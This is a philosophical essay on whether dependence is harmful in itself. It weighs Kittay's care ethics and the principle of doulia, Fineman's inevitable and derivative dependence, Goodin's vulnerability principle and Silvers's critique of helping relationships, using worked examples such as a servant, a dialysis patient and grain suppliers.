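# Is Dependence Itself Harmful? Care Ethics, Interdependence and Unaccountable Providers

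## What dependence is, and what it would mean for it to be harmful in itself

To depend on someone is to need something that you can get only through what they do or allow. Philosophers, feminist theorists and disability scholars have argued for decades over whether dependence is bad for people. It is often described as a weakness in political rhetoric. Care ethicists such as Eva Kittay, who put giving and receiving care at the centre of moral thought, regard it as an ordinary part of human life and no cause for shame. Others think the harm comes from the power a provider can hold over the people who need it, especially if the provider answers to nobody.

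A supermarket customer and a servant who eats at his master's table both rely on others for food. The customer probably relies on far more people, including growers, drivers and shelf-stackers she will never meet, and a long enough stoppage would leave her as hungry as dismissal would leave him. Yet most people would find the servant's position more troubling, even if the master is generous and the food is better. Several differences might explain this. The customer can go to another shop and owes nothing once she has paid, while the servant may have nowhere else to eat and may have to stay in his master's favour. The shop is also accountable to inspectors and courts, whereas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of domination, it is up to masters how they use their power. Reliance itself can't explain why the servant's position seems worse, because both people rely on others.

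Dependence comes in degrees. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed an influential measure in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), where A's dependence on B rises in proportion to A's investment in the goals that B controls and falls in proportion to A's chances of reaching those goals some other way. Likewise, dependence is deeper when the need is greater and the alternatives are worse. Depth also varies with whom one counts as the provider. The customer depends only slightly on any one supermarket but very deeply on the food system as a whole, so we can say how dependent she is only after specifying the provider.

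Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, objects to defining dependence by need. If only basic needs count, a middle-class student does not depend on the parents who pay the tuition fees, which seems wrong. A graded notion of dependence can cover this case: the student needs the fees in order to study, and the dependence is shallow or deep according to how much the degree matters and whether anyone else would lend the money. The minimal definition in Antweiler (2022), *On Dependence, Dependency, and a Dependency Turn*, raises a different difficulty. It holds that A and B stand in a relation of dependence if the link between them limits the agency or autonomy of at least one. This builds a loss into the concept, which partly settles whether dependence is harmful before any case is examined. More usefully, Antweiler advises against treating dependence, power, hierarchy and inequality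 as the same thing just because they may well cause one another.

Interdependence is dependence that runs both ways, directly between two parties or around a wider network. The master needs someone to cook and clean, so he and the servant are interdependent. But the servant is much more dependent if the master can hire a replacement within a week and the servant cannot find another job before winter. Cockburn therefore accepts "interdependence" as a description of whole economies but finds it too vague for any particular relationship inside them. Kittay, in *Dependency*, a keyword entry for a volume on disability studies, adds that nobody can acknowledge interdependence without first recognising dependence, and that at some points in life people depend on others and can do nothing for them in return.

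### Kinds of dependence and kinds of independence

Infants, people who are ill or severely impaired, and the frail old have bodily needs for others' help that no social arrangement can remove. The legal theorist Martha Fineman calls this inevitable dependence. Someone who spends her days looking after such a person has less time to earn a living, so she in turn needs support from a partner, an employer or the state. Fineman calls this derivative dependence. *Cracking the Foundational Myths* (Fineman, 2000) set out to expose the dependency hidden within the family, and linked it to the poverty of women and children. Llaguno's *Alienated dependence* reports that by 2004 Fineman had come to the view that everyone experiences inevitable dependence, but economic and social structures determine who experiences the derivative kind. On this view, societies tend to leave dependence to families when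 they ought to treat caretaking as creating a debt that all their members owe. Policy can therefore do a good deal about whether an infant's mother has to ask her husband for money.

Cockburn classifies economic dependence in two separate ways, by whom a person depends on and by how resources reach her. Dependence is personal when she relies on a particular individual, such as a spouse or parent, and impersonal when she relies on unspecified others, such as the taxpayers who fund a pension. It is practical when someone has to decide whether she gets a resource, as an employer decides whether to renew a contract or a lender whether to grant a mortgage. It is structural when rules and institutions deliver the resource without a new decision each time. Landlords are structurally dependent in this sense, since property and contract law move money from tenants to them every month.

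The two pairs are independent of each other. People who use a food bank rely on strangers, but no institution guarantees them anything. Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, comes from the state, but it goes to only one person in each household. Cockburn points out that this does nothing to protect other family members from depending, personally and practically, on the recipient. The kind of dependence also affects what people owe in return. Someone who relies on a relative may owe affection, housework or sexual favours. Someone who relies on a benefits office may owe attendance at meetings and proof of job applications. These terms can be harsh too, but the public can inspect them. On this scheme, the servant's dependence is personal and practical. The customer's dependence on the shop is impersonal and hardly practical, because shops seldom deliberate over who may buy bread. But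 she also depends on her job for wages, and if she lives in fear of her manager, that dependence is more like the servant's, though it doesn't show when she buys her dinner.

"Independence" is also ambiguous. It can mean self-sufficiency, which is meeting one's needs without help, or self-determination, which is deciding how one lives, whether or not others help carry out the decisions. Kittay, who takes the contrast from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, traces its practical importance to the Independent Living Movement, which disabled Americans founded in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Its members wanted accessible transport and housing, and personal assistants working under their direction. They needed as much help as before and wanted control over it. One of them, the sociologist Irving Zola, wrote that getting to places under his own power had taken a heavy toll on him, and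 he came to see independence as the quality of life he could have with help. This usage has an older precedent, since the historian Linda Gordon and the philosopher Nancy Fraser found that independence was once a status for elites who could command other people's services. The master in the example therefore counted as independent although he could not get his own dinner.

By definition, a person who depends on others is not self-sufficient. Whether she also loses some self-determination is an open question, and much of the argument about harm depends on the answer. But self-determination can't fully settle whether dependence is harmful. As Kittay notes, some impairments affect the capacity for it, and a person who employs a personal assistant may gain control of her own life by subordinating the assistant's life to hers.

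### Three claims about harm

People who call dependence bad may mean that it is shameful, that it always leaves the dependent person worse off in some way, or that it makes other wrongs possible. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others without contradiction.

Politicians often treat dependence as shameful. When the presidential candidate Mitt Romney called 47 per cent of Americans "dependent" in 2012, the public heard an insult. Fraser and Gordon, in a history of the word discussed in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, found that by the late twentieth century American politicians and commentators were using "dependency" to accuse single mothers of moral failing. The accusation treats a fact about a woman's circumstances as a flaw in her character. Cockburn replies that critics of welfare should be consistent. They ask how many recipients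 would be poor if state payments stopped, but one may equally ask how landlords and investors would live if the law stopped enforcing rents and loans. This reply exposes a double standard, but it does not show that dependence is free of shame, because a critic could extend the contempt to the rich. Rosa Luxemburg did so when she described bourgeois women as "parasites of the parasites", a phrase Cockburn (2018) quotes in *The Politics of Dependence*. If anything defeats the charge, it is that everybody depends on others for long stretches of life, and it is hard to see how a condition that nobody can escape could be a personal disgrace.

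A more modest claim, and one harder to dismiss, is that dependence always has some downside, even if it is small and the relationship is well worth it. Kittay grants that depending on another person, or even on a piece of equipment, can leave someone frustrated, angry and feeling helpless, apart from any stigma. A dependent person is also at risk of losing support, even if the support never stops.

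Dependence would be harmful in itself if it left a person worse off even when her provider behaves well, nobody thinks less of her, and she gets everything she needs. One can believe that dependence makes other wrongs possible without believing this. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom Cockburn discusses, equated the problem of dependency with the problem of exploitation. He saw the danger in relying on someone with discretionary control over resources, and argued that welfare rights reduce it by removing the discretion, though recipients still rely on the state. Llaguno likewise holds that dependence as such does not make people unfree, but insists that many present relations of dependence do.

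### A test

One way to pull these claims apart is to vary the depth of dependence and the accountability of the provider separately. A provider is accountable if those it serves, or their representatives, can demand reasons from it, obtain redress and replace it. Crossing the two gives four cases:

- **Shallow and accountable:** the customer with several regulated supermarkets nearby.
- **Deep and accountable:** a dialysis patient who can reach only one hospital, but whose hospital has inspectors, an effective complaints procedure and a board that the public can remove.
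- **Shallow and unaccountable:** a walker whose favourite path crosses a private estate, which the owner may close on a whim.
- **Deep and unaccountable:** the servant with nowhere else to go.

The comparison is fair only if all four providers behave equally well. Otherwise it would merely show that bad treatment is bad.

| View | Customer | Patient | Walker | Servant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence is shameful | Slight shame | Great shame | Slight shame | Great shame |
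| Dependence always has a cost | Small cost | Larger cost | Small cost | Larger cost, plus any harm from the master's power |
| Dependence is ordinary | No harm | No harm, perhaps a valuable relationship | No harm | Harm if care fails or carers lack support, none from needing help |
| The harm is unchecked power | No harm | No harm | Little harm | Serious harm, even under a kind master |

The patient's case matters most, because people who think dependence unavoidably does some harm disagree about it with people who blame unchecked power. Kidney failure is a misfortune whoever treats it, so we should compare her with an equally ill person who can choose among three good clinics. If she is worse off than that person, even though her only hospital is just as good and just as accountable, then the depth of her dependence does some harm of its own.

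The two dimensions also overlap somewhat, since poor alternatives deepen dependence and the power to replace a provider is part of accountability. But a person can still depend deeply on an accountable provider if she cannot leave it but can help remove those who run it. The patient has no other hospital to go to, but she and her fellow citizens can dismiss the people who run this one.

Even if only the servant suffers serious harm, dependence could still be part of the cause. It could be harmless alone but necessary to a harm that arises only when it is combined with unchecked power. The owner of the estate also answers to nobody, yet he can do little to the walker, because a provider has no hold over people who do not need it. If the servant's harm requires both conditions, either giving the servant somewhere else to eat or making the master answer for what he does would remedy it. Where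 dependence is inevitable, nobody can remove the need itself, so preventing harm depends much more on choosing providers and holding them to account.

### Whom theorists have in mind

Part of the disagreement may also arise because, as van der Weele (2021) argues from a reading of the literature on care, philosophers picture different people when they write about dependency. *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* begins with three philosophers who reach very different conclusions: Anita Silvers warns that caring relationships invite the marginalisation of whoever receives the care, Kittay calls for people to embrace the dependencies they need, and Judith Butler describes dependency as unbearable. Van der Weele finds four such figures behind these differing views of dependency.

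Writers whose model of dependence is the infant, such as Virginia Held and Joan Tronto, easily see that dependence is universal and nothing to be ashamed of, since nobody survives infancy without care. They tend to overlook that people who need care often do not receive it, and that dependence often continues into adulthood. A severely disabled child, for example, may outlive the parents she relies on.

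Disability studies made the physically disabled person a central example of dependence, partly in reply to care ethicists. Mike Oliver argued that the social policies of industrial societies create disabled people's dependency, and Silvers that disabled people have to be submissive in return for good treatment. Writers who focus on this example notice patronising services and the loss of control, but are more likely to overlook carers, who may themselves be exploited, and people who cannot run their own lives. By setting dependence against autonomy, these writers may also deepen the stigma they want to remove.

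Kittay's model of a dependent person is her daughter Sesha, who has severe intellectual disabilities, does not speak, and will always need help with everything. Her example shows that carers need support and that self-determination cannot be the measure of every good life. Van der Weele worries that people who reason from it overlook what dependent people do for themselves, including their capacity to object and resist. Another model, which he finds chiefly in Butler's work, is the refugee, who relies on states and economies made up of people she has never met. This model shows that politics makes some people far more dependent than others, and that even very dependent people can resist. But Butler's suspicion of care offers little help in telling good care from bad, which is what someone who needs help to eat and wash most wants to know.

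The clearest evidence that such examples shape opinions is that the disability scholar Jenny Morris changed her mind. In 1997 she wrote that one cannot have both care and empowerment. Four years later she described a young man whose parents, teachers and care staff had told her that he had no way of indicating yes or no. After he left his residential school and began attending a day centre, she saw him taking an active part in relationships there, thanks to carers who had started from his right to communicate. She still opposed socially created dependency but no longer thought care and empowerment were incompatible. One person's change of mind is weak evidence for a claim about a whole literature, and van der Weele himself notes that others softened their views while still writing about physical disability. He concludes that the influence also runs the other way, since writers may choose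 or trim examples to suit what they already believe about care.

He doubts that the dispute can be resolved, because each writer's picture is deliberately incomplete, but it may be more tractable than he thinks. All four figures can be deeply dependent, but they differ in who could hold the provider to account. A physically disabled adult can do it herself if she has the authority to hire and dismiss her assistants. An infant and Sesha cannot, so someone must do it for them. The political theorist Laura Back objects to leaving that role to the primary caregiver alone. The caregiver would then be accountable only to themselves. Refugees can speak for themselves, but they generally have no vote in the country whose decisions determine whether they have shelter.

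## The case that dependence is ordinary: Kittay and care ethics

Care ethics grew out of a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg had described moral development as progress towards abstract principles of justice, and in his studies more men than women completed it. Carol Gilligan replied in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that women tended to reason about relationships instead, and that this was no less mature. Feminists soon used her reply to criticise liberal theories of justice, as the political theorist Rita Koganzon recounts in The New Atlantis' *Who Wants Populist Family Policy?* (2026). Those theories described the rights of autonomous adults and mostly left out people who cannot be autonomous and those who look after them.

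Kittay came to the subject from the philosophy of language. She told the podcast Careful Thinking, in *Disability, dependency, and care*, that she had gone to a conference on intellectual disability where the philosophers seemed to know nothing about it. Their discussion had nothing to do with her life with her daughter Sesha. She was also wondering why feminist criticism of mainstream political theory kept falling short, and she came to think that the two puzzles had the same answer.

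### From the infant to the theory of justice

Kittay set out her answer in *Women, Welfare, and a Public Ethic of Care* (1997), just after the United States had abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which had guaranteed poor mothers a basic income for sixty years. She developed the answer at length in *Love's Labor* (1999). The argument starts from the inevitable dependence of infancy, illness and old age. Someone has to look after people who are dependent in these ways and know them well enough to see their particular needs. Kittay calls the person who needs care the charge, and anyone who provides it, paid or unpaid, a dependency worker.

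The dependency worker then falls into what Fineman calls derivative dependence and loses bargaining power. An ordinary employee who dislikes the terms can threaten to leave, but a mother who lives on her husband's wage puts her child at risk if she leaves, and she is usually too attached to the child to consider it. Kittay borrows the economist Amartya Sen's term "cooperative conflict" for such relationships, where both people gain by staying together but the one with more to lose from a break has to settle for less. A man who did the same work would be in the same position. Dependency workers also find it harder to speak up in politics, especially against whoever supports them.

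If Kittay is right, a theory that treats society as an association of independent equals leaves out charges, who are not independent, and dependency workers, who lose their independence by looking after them. She thinks this explains why so many women still lacked equality after the legal barriers fell. The law now allowed them to be independent citizens, but they could do so only if someone else did the caring.

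Kittay mainly criticizes the liberal philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what terms of cooperation would be fair among free and equal citizens, and assumed they would be "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". He set aside people whose disabilities would always prevent them from contributing in the normal way. Kittay objects that dependency is missing from every part of the resulting theory. Rawls's list of primary goods, the things people need whatever else they want from life, includes income and basic liberties but not care. His account of citizens' moral powers omits the ability to give and receive care, and his idea of social cooperation has no place for people who cannot take part in it.

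Rawls was aware of the problem. The University of Waterloo's *Kittay's critique of Rawls*, a set of course notes that largely sides with Kittay, quotes him as accepting that raising children is socially necessary labour. He also mentioned a proposal that the law should entitle a wife who does this work to half of what her husband earns during the marriage. He thought philosophers should first work out justice for the simpler case, then see whether the theory could be extended to severe disability. He allowed that they might have to reject the theory if it could not.

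A theory can reasonably start from a simplified case if what it leaves out would not change the rest. But leaving out everyone who needs care also leaves out the work of caring for them, which a large share of the remaining citizens do. The simplified case therefore misdescribes even healthy adults. It is also unclear whether the theory can be extended as Rawls hoped. In *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice*, Wolf (2023) argues that both Rawls and Asha Bhandary, a philosopher who has tried to include care in liberalism, rely on David Hume's account of the conditions under which justice applies. People who need lifelong care then have nobody to represent them when the principles are chosen, because they are not full cooperators.

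Kittay also has a reply to the proposal about shared income. A family with one earner and one carer is less self-sufficient than it looks, because the earner depends on an employer, who depends on a market. She calls these "nested dependencies". A charge relies on a carer, who relies on a provider, who relies on others in turn, and trouble at any level eventually reaches the charge. Many earners also cannot support a family. In March 1994, according to figures she cites, 9 per cent of American married couples were poor, and 12 per cent of poor families had someone working full time all year. Sharing a low wage would give the carer little, and a mother with no husband has no husband's wage to share.

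### Doulia, or who looks after the carer

Kittay's remedy is a principle she calls doulia, after the doula, a woman who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. She argues that because all of us needed care to survive and thrive, we should provide the conditions in which others, including carers, can get the care they need. Society at large is responsible for the carers, who are in turn responsible for their charges.

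Kittay describes a form of reciprocity in which people need not return help to the person who gave it. She sums it up with the saying "What goes round comes round". A man may never look after the mother who raised him, but he can pass on what he received by raising a child, or by paying taxes that let someone else do so. Kittay finds a precedent in Rawls, who held that each generation should leave enough for the next, although the next can never give anything back.

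Kittay refuses to make care conditional on the recipient giving something back, because that would exclude exactly those who need care most. She is also wary of the argument, often made by campaigners for disabled people, that support saves public money in the long run by allowing people to work. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) points out that the Americans with Disabilities Act opens with a complaint about the billions of dollars lost to "dependency and nonproductivity". The argument helps people who can work but weakens the claims of those who never will, including her daughter Sesha. In her essay on the word "dependency", Kittay adds that when officials expect work from people who cannot do it, those people end up with pointless tasks instead of things they might have enjoyed. Sesha does give something in return, which Kittay describes as joy and love,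 but her claim to care does not depend on it.

When one party pays for work and another benefits from it, it is unclear whom the worker should answer to. Workers normally answer to whoever pays them, so if the state pays a mother to bring up her children, it might seem entitled to supervise how she does it. Kittay replies that the carer should answer first to the person who benefits, the charge, who has a right to good care. The state must see that the carer is paid and that nobody neglects or abuses the charge. It already has that second duty towards every child, and paying the mother does not enlarge it. This answer is neat in principle, but an infant cannot exercise a right to complain, so its protection still depends on a relative or an official noticing that something is wrong.

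*Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) makes the related objection that Kittay's nested obligations produce a two-tiered system of justice, in which the relationship between carer and charge is private and politics begins only outside it. That would be bad for women, who do most of the caring, and for disabled people, who would reach the public world only through their carers. The article proposes starting instead from the disabled person's membership of the political community. Kittay's principle of doulia could perhaps accommodate this change, since it does not require the charge's claims on society to pass through the carer.

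Kittay wants the state to pay for dependency work much as it pays unemployment insurance, as a routine benefit open to everyone. A mother could keep the money and stay at home or spend it on a nursery, and a son could use it to look after an ailing parent. Carers would get holidays and health cover, and retraining once their charges no longer needed them. Hired carers would earn good wages, because a society that exploits some women to free others has not honoured the principle. She prefers universal benefits because they carry less stigma, and compares them to pavement ramps, which help wheelchair users just as much when people with pushchairs use them too.

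### Goodin and the source of the duty

Doulia treats care as a debt we incur by receiving it, but infants do not ask to be looked after, and someone whose parents neglected him would seem to owe less than someone with a happy childhood, even though the people who now need him may need him just as much. Robert Goodin offers a different foundation in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). *The Vulnerability Principle*, a commentary on the book, explains that he traced all our responsibilities to one source: the more another person's interests depend on my choices, the greater my special responsibility to protect them. Parents owe their children a great deal because nobody else's choices affect the children so much. A stranger on an empty beach who sees a child struggling in the water is briefly in a similar position, though he has made no promise.

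Goodin concluded that our duties extend well beyond our families and our promises, and that state welfare services are morally on a par with what we do for relatives and friends. Kittay shares his worry about exploitation but says his case for public support should also cover the carer, since caring makes her vulnerable too. Without that addition, Goodin's principle could work against carers. If a daughter moves in to help her father, he comes to rely on her, and she owes him more each month while her brother, who stayed away, owes little. Once we count the daughter's own vulnerability, her brother and the state have duties to her as well.

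Goodin's principle is harder to reconcile with the idea that dependence is harmless. He thinks people have a duty to protect anyone who depends on them, because what they do could harm that person. This risk is not itself a harm, and a good provider may keep it very small, but the principle still implies that dependence calls for safeguards.

### The fifth register and the comparison with air

In their history of the word "dependency", Fraser and Gordon distinguished four registers. Economic dependency means relying on someone else for a living. Sociolegal dependency means lacking a separate legal standing, as wives once did, and political dependency means being ruled by others, as colonies were. In the characterological register, dependency is a defect of personality, such as laziness or weakness of will. Kittay noticed that disability played no part in this history and added a fifth register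 for inevitable dependence. Laws can change a wife's legal standing or a colony's government, but not a newborn's need to be fed. She thinks that without the fifth register we also overlook the carers.

Kittay says that dependence on other people is so basic that despising it is as odd as decrying our dependence on air. She also compares it to our need for food. Nobody can escape hunger, yet people have built family meals, cuisines and much of their social life around it. Similarly, she suggests, dependence on other people may not always be pleasant, but it need not always be unwelcome.

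Comparing dependence to our need for air helps answer contempt for dependent people, since nobody thinks less of a person for breathing. The comparison is less reassuring about harm, because people worry about depending on someone who could choose to withhold what they need, and ordinarily nobody can withhold air. If one family owned the air, we would immediately object to our dependence, even though our need for air would be the same. Food is a better comparison because the same need can be met at a family dinner or can leave a servant anxious about his master's mood.

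Kittay warns that because the most familiar example of the fifth register is the child, people tend to treat a dependent adult as childish and incompetent. To show what adult dependence can look like, she cites the psychologist Margret Baltes, who studied frail old people in supported housing. Baltes distinguished learned helplessness, in which people give up trying because nothing they do has a predictable effect, from learned dependency, in which they learn that needing help brings them company. A resident who needs help getting dressed has company while being helped, whereas one who manages alone gets little response. Some residents accepted help with tasks they could have done themselves with great effort, and saved their energy for things they cared about more. Kittay calls this "managed dependence" and thinks it made their lives richer and more effective.

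These residents gave up some self-sufficiency but kept their self-determination, since they chose where to use their strength. The other half of Baltes's finding is more troubling. A resident who has to be helpless before anyone will talk to her loses abilities in exchange for company, and she might well have kept both if the staff had stopped to chat while she buttoned her own cardigan. Managed dependence seems to need surroundings in which accepting help is one good option among several.

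### Acknowledged dependence

Kittay says the more successful residents showed "the virtue of acknowledged dependence", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Maier (2025), in *On Dignity and Dependence*, summarizes MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) as arguing that relying on others is a feature of our species, not a design flaw. Knowledge and experience can increase a person's autonomy, but it always remains limited, and a just society understands what its different members need and commits generously to providing it. Calling acknowledged dependence a virtue implies that people can depend on others well or badly. Kittay writes of giving care generously and receiving it graciously, and both take practice. An old man who insists on climbing the stairs alone and falls has failed to acknowledge his dependence, and so has his healthy son if he votes as though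 he will never need a nurse.

When Gilligan asked high-school girls what dependence meant, some contrasted it with independence and others with isolation. Kittay thinks the first contrast has crowded out the second, so people overlook the connection to others that dependence can bring. Her example is the comedian Richard Pryor, who told an astonished radio interviewer in 2000 that multiple sclerosis was the best thing that had ever happened to him. He had never felt able to trust anyone, but now that he could not cross a room without help, he had to learn to trust people.

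Pryor's remark is good evidence that deep dependence can bring something valuable, at least to a man who had gone without it. It doesn't show that dependence is the only way to get it, since many people trust their friends and have company without needing physical help. Some people, though, may never let others close until they have no choice. Pryor's good fortune also depended on who was helping him. If his helpers had been careless or cruel, he would have had good reason to go on trusting nobody.

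### Sargeant and Koganzon

The idea has recently found a new audience among American conservatives. In *The Dignity of Dependence* (2025), Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic writer and policy researcher, attacks two assumptions: that women must be interchangeable with men to be their equals, and that dependence interrupts the proper course of a life. She told Keating, in an interview also titled *The Dignity of Dependence*, that people treat a brief stretch of adulthood, when their parents are well, they have no children and work is going smoothly, as the model for a whole life, and count everything else as a kind of failure. She thinks men can keep up this pretence for longer than women, but nobody can do so for life. Mere Orthodoxy's *The Presence of Christ in Our Dependence* quotes the book as saying that vulnerability "cannot be solved, it can only be shared".

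Her proposals are mostly practical. Employers should keep some slack so that a birth or death in the family does not bring work to a halt. Mothers should receive $2,000 when a child is born. She also urges readers to ask their friends for help before offering any, because she argues that offering always puts the giver in the superior position. Someone who asks first shows her friends that needing help is all right, which makes it easier for them to ask her later.

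Koganzon questions the need to revive this argument now, since care ethicists made it against liberalism in the 1980s and both socialists and nationalists have since turned against the autonomous individual. She worries more about where the argument leads. Sargeant wants the state to pay for care in order to strengthen the family, but if need is the guide, socialists who would abolish the family and share out all caring can claim to meet more of it. Koganzon also argues that the government must regulate whatever it subsidises, so each new benefit makes the family less private. She suspects that only Catholicism, which most voters do not share, stops Sargeant from following the argument to its conclusion.

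Sargeant and Koganzon continued the argument in *A State That Supports Families, or a State-Shaped Family?* (2026). Sargeant answered the question "Why now?" by saying that the account is true and that a just society cannot be built on a false picture of the person. She described circles of care that begin with a baby and widen to include the mother, then the family and neighbours around her. She argued that government could help by removing obstacles, for example by letting mothers use childcare vouchers for their own time at home and by no longer cutting a disabled adult's benefits because his parents cook him dinner. To keep the state from intruding, she would rely on subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller can do. Koganzon was unpersuaded and replied that unless someone draws a boundary between the family and the world's needs,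 the family will be "drowned in a sea of need".

Neither Sargeant nor Koganzon denies that people depend on one another. They disagree about who should provide, and about what a powerful provider will want in return. Kittay's claim that public payment brings no extra right of supervision would help Sargeant, but Kittay's own history of American welfare helps Koganzon more. The reformers who won pensions for mothers in the early twentieth century meant well and had the money, and they also inspected the mothers' housekeeping, monitored their sexual conduct and tried to correct the way immigrant women fed their children. Kittay has since grown more cautious. She told Careful Thinking that she had once regarded the state as the ultimate form of doulia but now doubts whether that would be good, given how power is distributed. She has become interested in communities of disabled people who care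 for one another, though she notes that they often still need a non-disabled person to help.

### What universality can prove

Everyone depends on others for some of their life, so dependence is not abnormal. This also partly undermines the charge that dependence is shameful, but a critic may reply that nobody is ashamed of having been a baby, and that the contempt is for adults who still cannot manage. Kittay answers that people without disabilities are only "temporarily abled". Any of us may become disabled tomorrow, and most of us will if we live long enough. Her argument covers people who are dependent because of illness, impairment or old age, as well as carers, since somebody has to do their work. Defending a healthy man of forty who chooses to live off his parents would require a different argument.

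Dependence can be universal and still be harmful, just as everyone falls ill and illness is still bad for us. Formosa makes the same point about vulnerability in general in *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*. Some vulnerabilities, such as our susceptibility to polio, are simply bad and worth eliminating. Others are worth keeping for what comes with them. Having no friends would protect a person from disloyal ones, but she would lose more than she gained. A few are valuable in themselves, such as the possibility of losing a game, without which the game would be dull. Formosa warns that when writers urge us to "acknowledge" our vulnerability as part of being human, they can make all of it seem normal, including the parts we could remove.

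The step from "everyone is dependent" to "dependence is harmless" therefore needs a further premise. That premise can't be that nothing that belongs to every human life is bad for us, because grief and death belong to every human life. Kittay herself says that we dread some inevitable things. The premise also can't simply be that dependence brings goods such as trust and closeness. Those goods may make dependence worth having on balance, as friendship is worth the risk of betrayal, but they don't show that it is harmless.

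Kittay concedes that dependence can bring frustration, anger and helplessness, and she counts these as separate from stigma and from any blow to self-worth. Her concession rules out the premise that everything bad about being dependent has some other cause, such as stigma, poor care, exhausted carers or a provider who abuses his position. Much of what care ethicists have written about welfare offices and family life supports that premise. If it were true, removing those causes would leave nothing to complain of in dependence itself.

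Blaming the impairment does not save the premise, because the impairment may not explain all of a dependent person's frustration. A man whose hands shake too much to hold a spoon has reason to be frustrated with his hands, whoever feeds him. But he may also be frustrated because he is hungry and his helper is ten minutes late. Another man with the same tremor and a spoon that corrects for it would not have to wait. The wait comes from needing someone else, even if the helper is kind and has a good excuse. It is minor on one evening but probably matters more when repeated over thirty years.

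Kittay's concession that dependence is sometimes hard to bear does not weaken her case for doulia. The case requires only that people cannot avoid dependence and that they and their carers have a claim on everyone else, and the hardship strengthens that claim. But having made the concession, she could not confidently say that the dialysis patient who can reach only one hospital suffers no harm. She does not say that dependence is always painful, and she leaves open how much of the pain would remain if the care were good and the patient had a say in it.

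## The case that dependence always has a cost

Suppose the dialysis patient's only hospital is excellent, its staff are kind, and she and her neighbours can dismiss the board. Anyone who thinks dependence always involves a loss must say what she still loses. The loss might come from the chance that the hospital will fail anyway, from abilities that fade because she relies on it, from her position as someone who has to accept help, or from the resentment that unavoidable need can cause.

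### When a willing provider fails

A provider can be kind and answerable and still fall ill, go bankrupt or lose a harvest. Suppose a household buys all its grain from one farmer, who fails to deliver one year in 50. The household then goes short one year in 50. Suing the farmer may get the money back, but it won't replace the missing grain. If the household adds a second farmer who is just as reliable, and whose failures are unrelated to the first farmer's, both will fail together only one year in 2,500 (1/50 × 1/50). But if a drought ruins both farms one year in 100, the household goes short at least that often, which is 25 times as often as with independent farmers.

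The household might grow its own grain and depend on nobody. It has less land and less skill than the farmers, and one bad back can ruin the harvest, so suppose it fails in 10 per cent of years. The household then goes short five times as often as it did with one farmer, and 250 times as often as with two independent ones. Illness that keeps people out of the fields also means they need more care, so self-provision tends to fail when they need more help.

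The risk that the farmer will fail is a cost of relying on him, and even a household that never went short would have had good reason to pay something for a second supplier. But that risk is a reason to stop relying on him only if the household has a safer alternative, and in this example self-sufficiency is riskier. The figures are invented, and a family with a deep well and an unreliable water company might rightly conclude that self-sufficiency is safer.

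The same arithmetic applies to the dialysis patient. If a flood or a broken water supply closes her hospital's unit in one year in fifty, she misses treatment in those years. A patient with three equally reliable and independent clinics would find them all shut in one year in 125,000. The first patient is worse off, and no complaints procedure will change that. But she is worse off because she has a single source of treatment, and a patient who treated himself at home with one machine would have the same problem, since someone who relies only on himself also has just one source.

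### Skills that fade

People who rely on others for a task usually stop practising it, and the skill is often slow to come back. A man whose wife has handled the money for forty years may not be able to understand a pension statement when she dies, and will find it hard to start learning at seventy-five. Others never learn the skill. The sociologist Tom Shakespeare (2000), in *Helpful*, reports a disabled person's comparison with the healthy teenager who thinks he is independent while someone else irons his shirts, cooks his meals and cleans his toilet.

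Losing a skill makes a provider's failure more dangerous. If the household buys from one farmer but keeps up its own plot, and the two fail independently, it goes short in only 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2 per cent of years. If nobody remembers how to sow after twenty years of buying grain, and the plot would now fail every other year, the household would go short in 1 per cent of years, five times as often. It would probably not notice the change until the farmer failed to supply it.

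The widower also could not have judged whether his wife was managing the money well. Holding a provider to account requires someone who can judge the work, so people who lose a skill may be less able to hold to account those who use it on their behalf. Inspectors and auditors can judge the work instead, but then people depend on them too.

Nobody can keep up every skill, because time spent on one is taken from another. A surgeon who grew all her own food would be a worse surgeon. Campaigners for independent living make a similar complaint about rehabilitation, which, as Shakespeare explains, traditionally taught disabled people to dress themselves or make a cup of tea even when they might have spent the time on something more useful. Relying on others can also teach new skills. Laura Hershey, an American activist whom he quotes, hired and trained her own attendants for years, and persuaded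 new ones that her way of getting into her wheelchair was better than the one they had learned on a course. The argument from fading skills applies to people who could have kept the skill, and even for them the loss has to be weighed against what they learned instead. It hardly applies to a newborn or to Kittay's daughter Sesha, who have no such skills to lose.

### Silvers on being helped

Anita Silvers argued that helping relationships put the helped person at a disadvantage however well the helper behaves. According to the summary of her argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Disability*, helpers choose how they will help, but the people they help cannot choose how to be helped. If a woman's main connection to others is that they help her, refusing an offer may leave her alone, so she has a reason to accept help in whatever form it comes and to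 be pleasant about it. In a passage van der Weele quotes, Silvers adds that dependent people have to "profess incompetence" to get the care they are entitled to.

This can happen even when the helper is kind. Suppose a woman cannot walk far, and a neighbour drives her to the shops every Tuesday. She would rather go on Thursdays, when a friend of hers works on the till, but he is giving up his morning and she doesn't want to seem ungrateful. He would gladly change the day, but she never asks, and over the years she arranges her week around his convenience. Schuyt, in *The Magnetism of Power in Helping Relationships*, calls this asymmetry between helper and helped the driving force of every social intervention and also its weakest point.

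In *Reconciling Equality to Difference* (1995), Silvers argued that replacing equality with caring or trust repeats the repression of people who are already marginalised. Care ethicists want the strong to respond attentively to the weak. Silvers thought this threatened "an even more oppressive paternalism", and wanted disabled people to have equal standing that did not depend on anyone's attentiveness.

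Yet a taxi voucher would solve most of the woman's problem. She would still need a lift, but she could choose the day. Silvers's premise that people cannot choose how to be helped is true of favours but much less true of help they pay for or can claim by right. Her argument is therefore stronger against leaving people to the kindness of others than against dependence itself. It still has some force when the help is intimate. As Kittay points out, we depend on farmers but pay a middleman and seldom meet them, whereas someone who needs physical care has to live alongside the person who provides it. A woman who complains about her assistant in the morning may need the same assistant to put her to bed that night.

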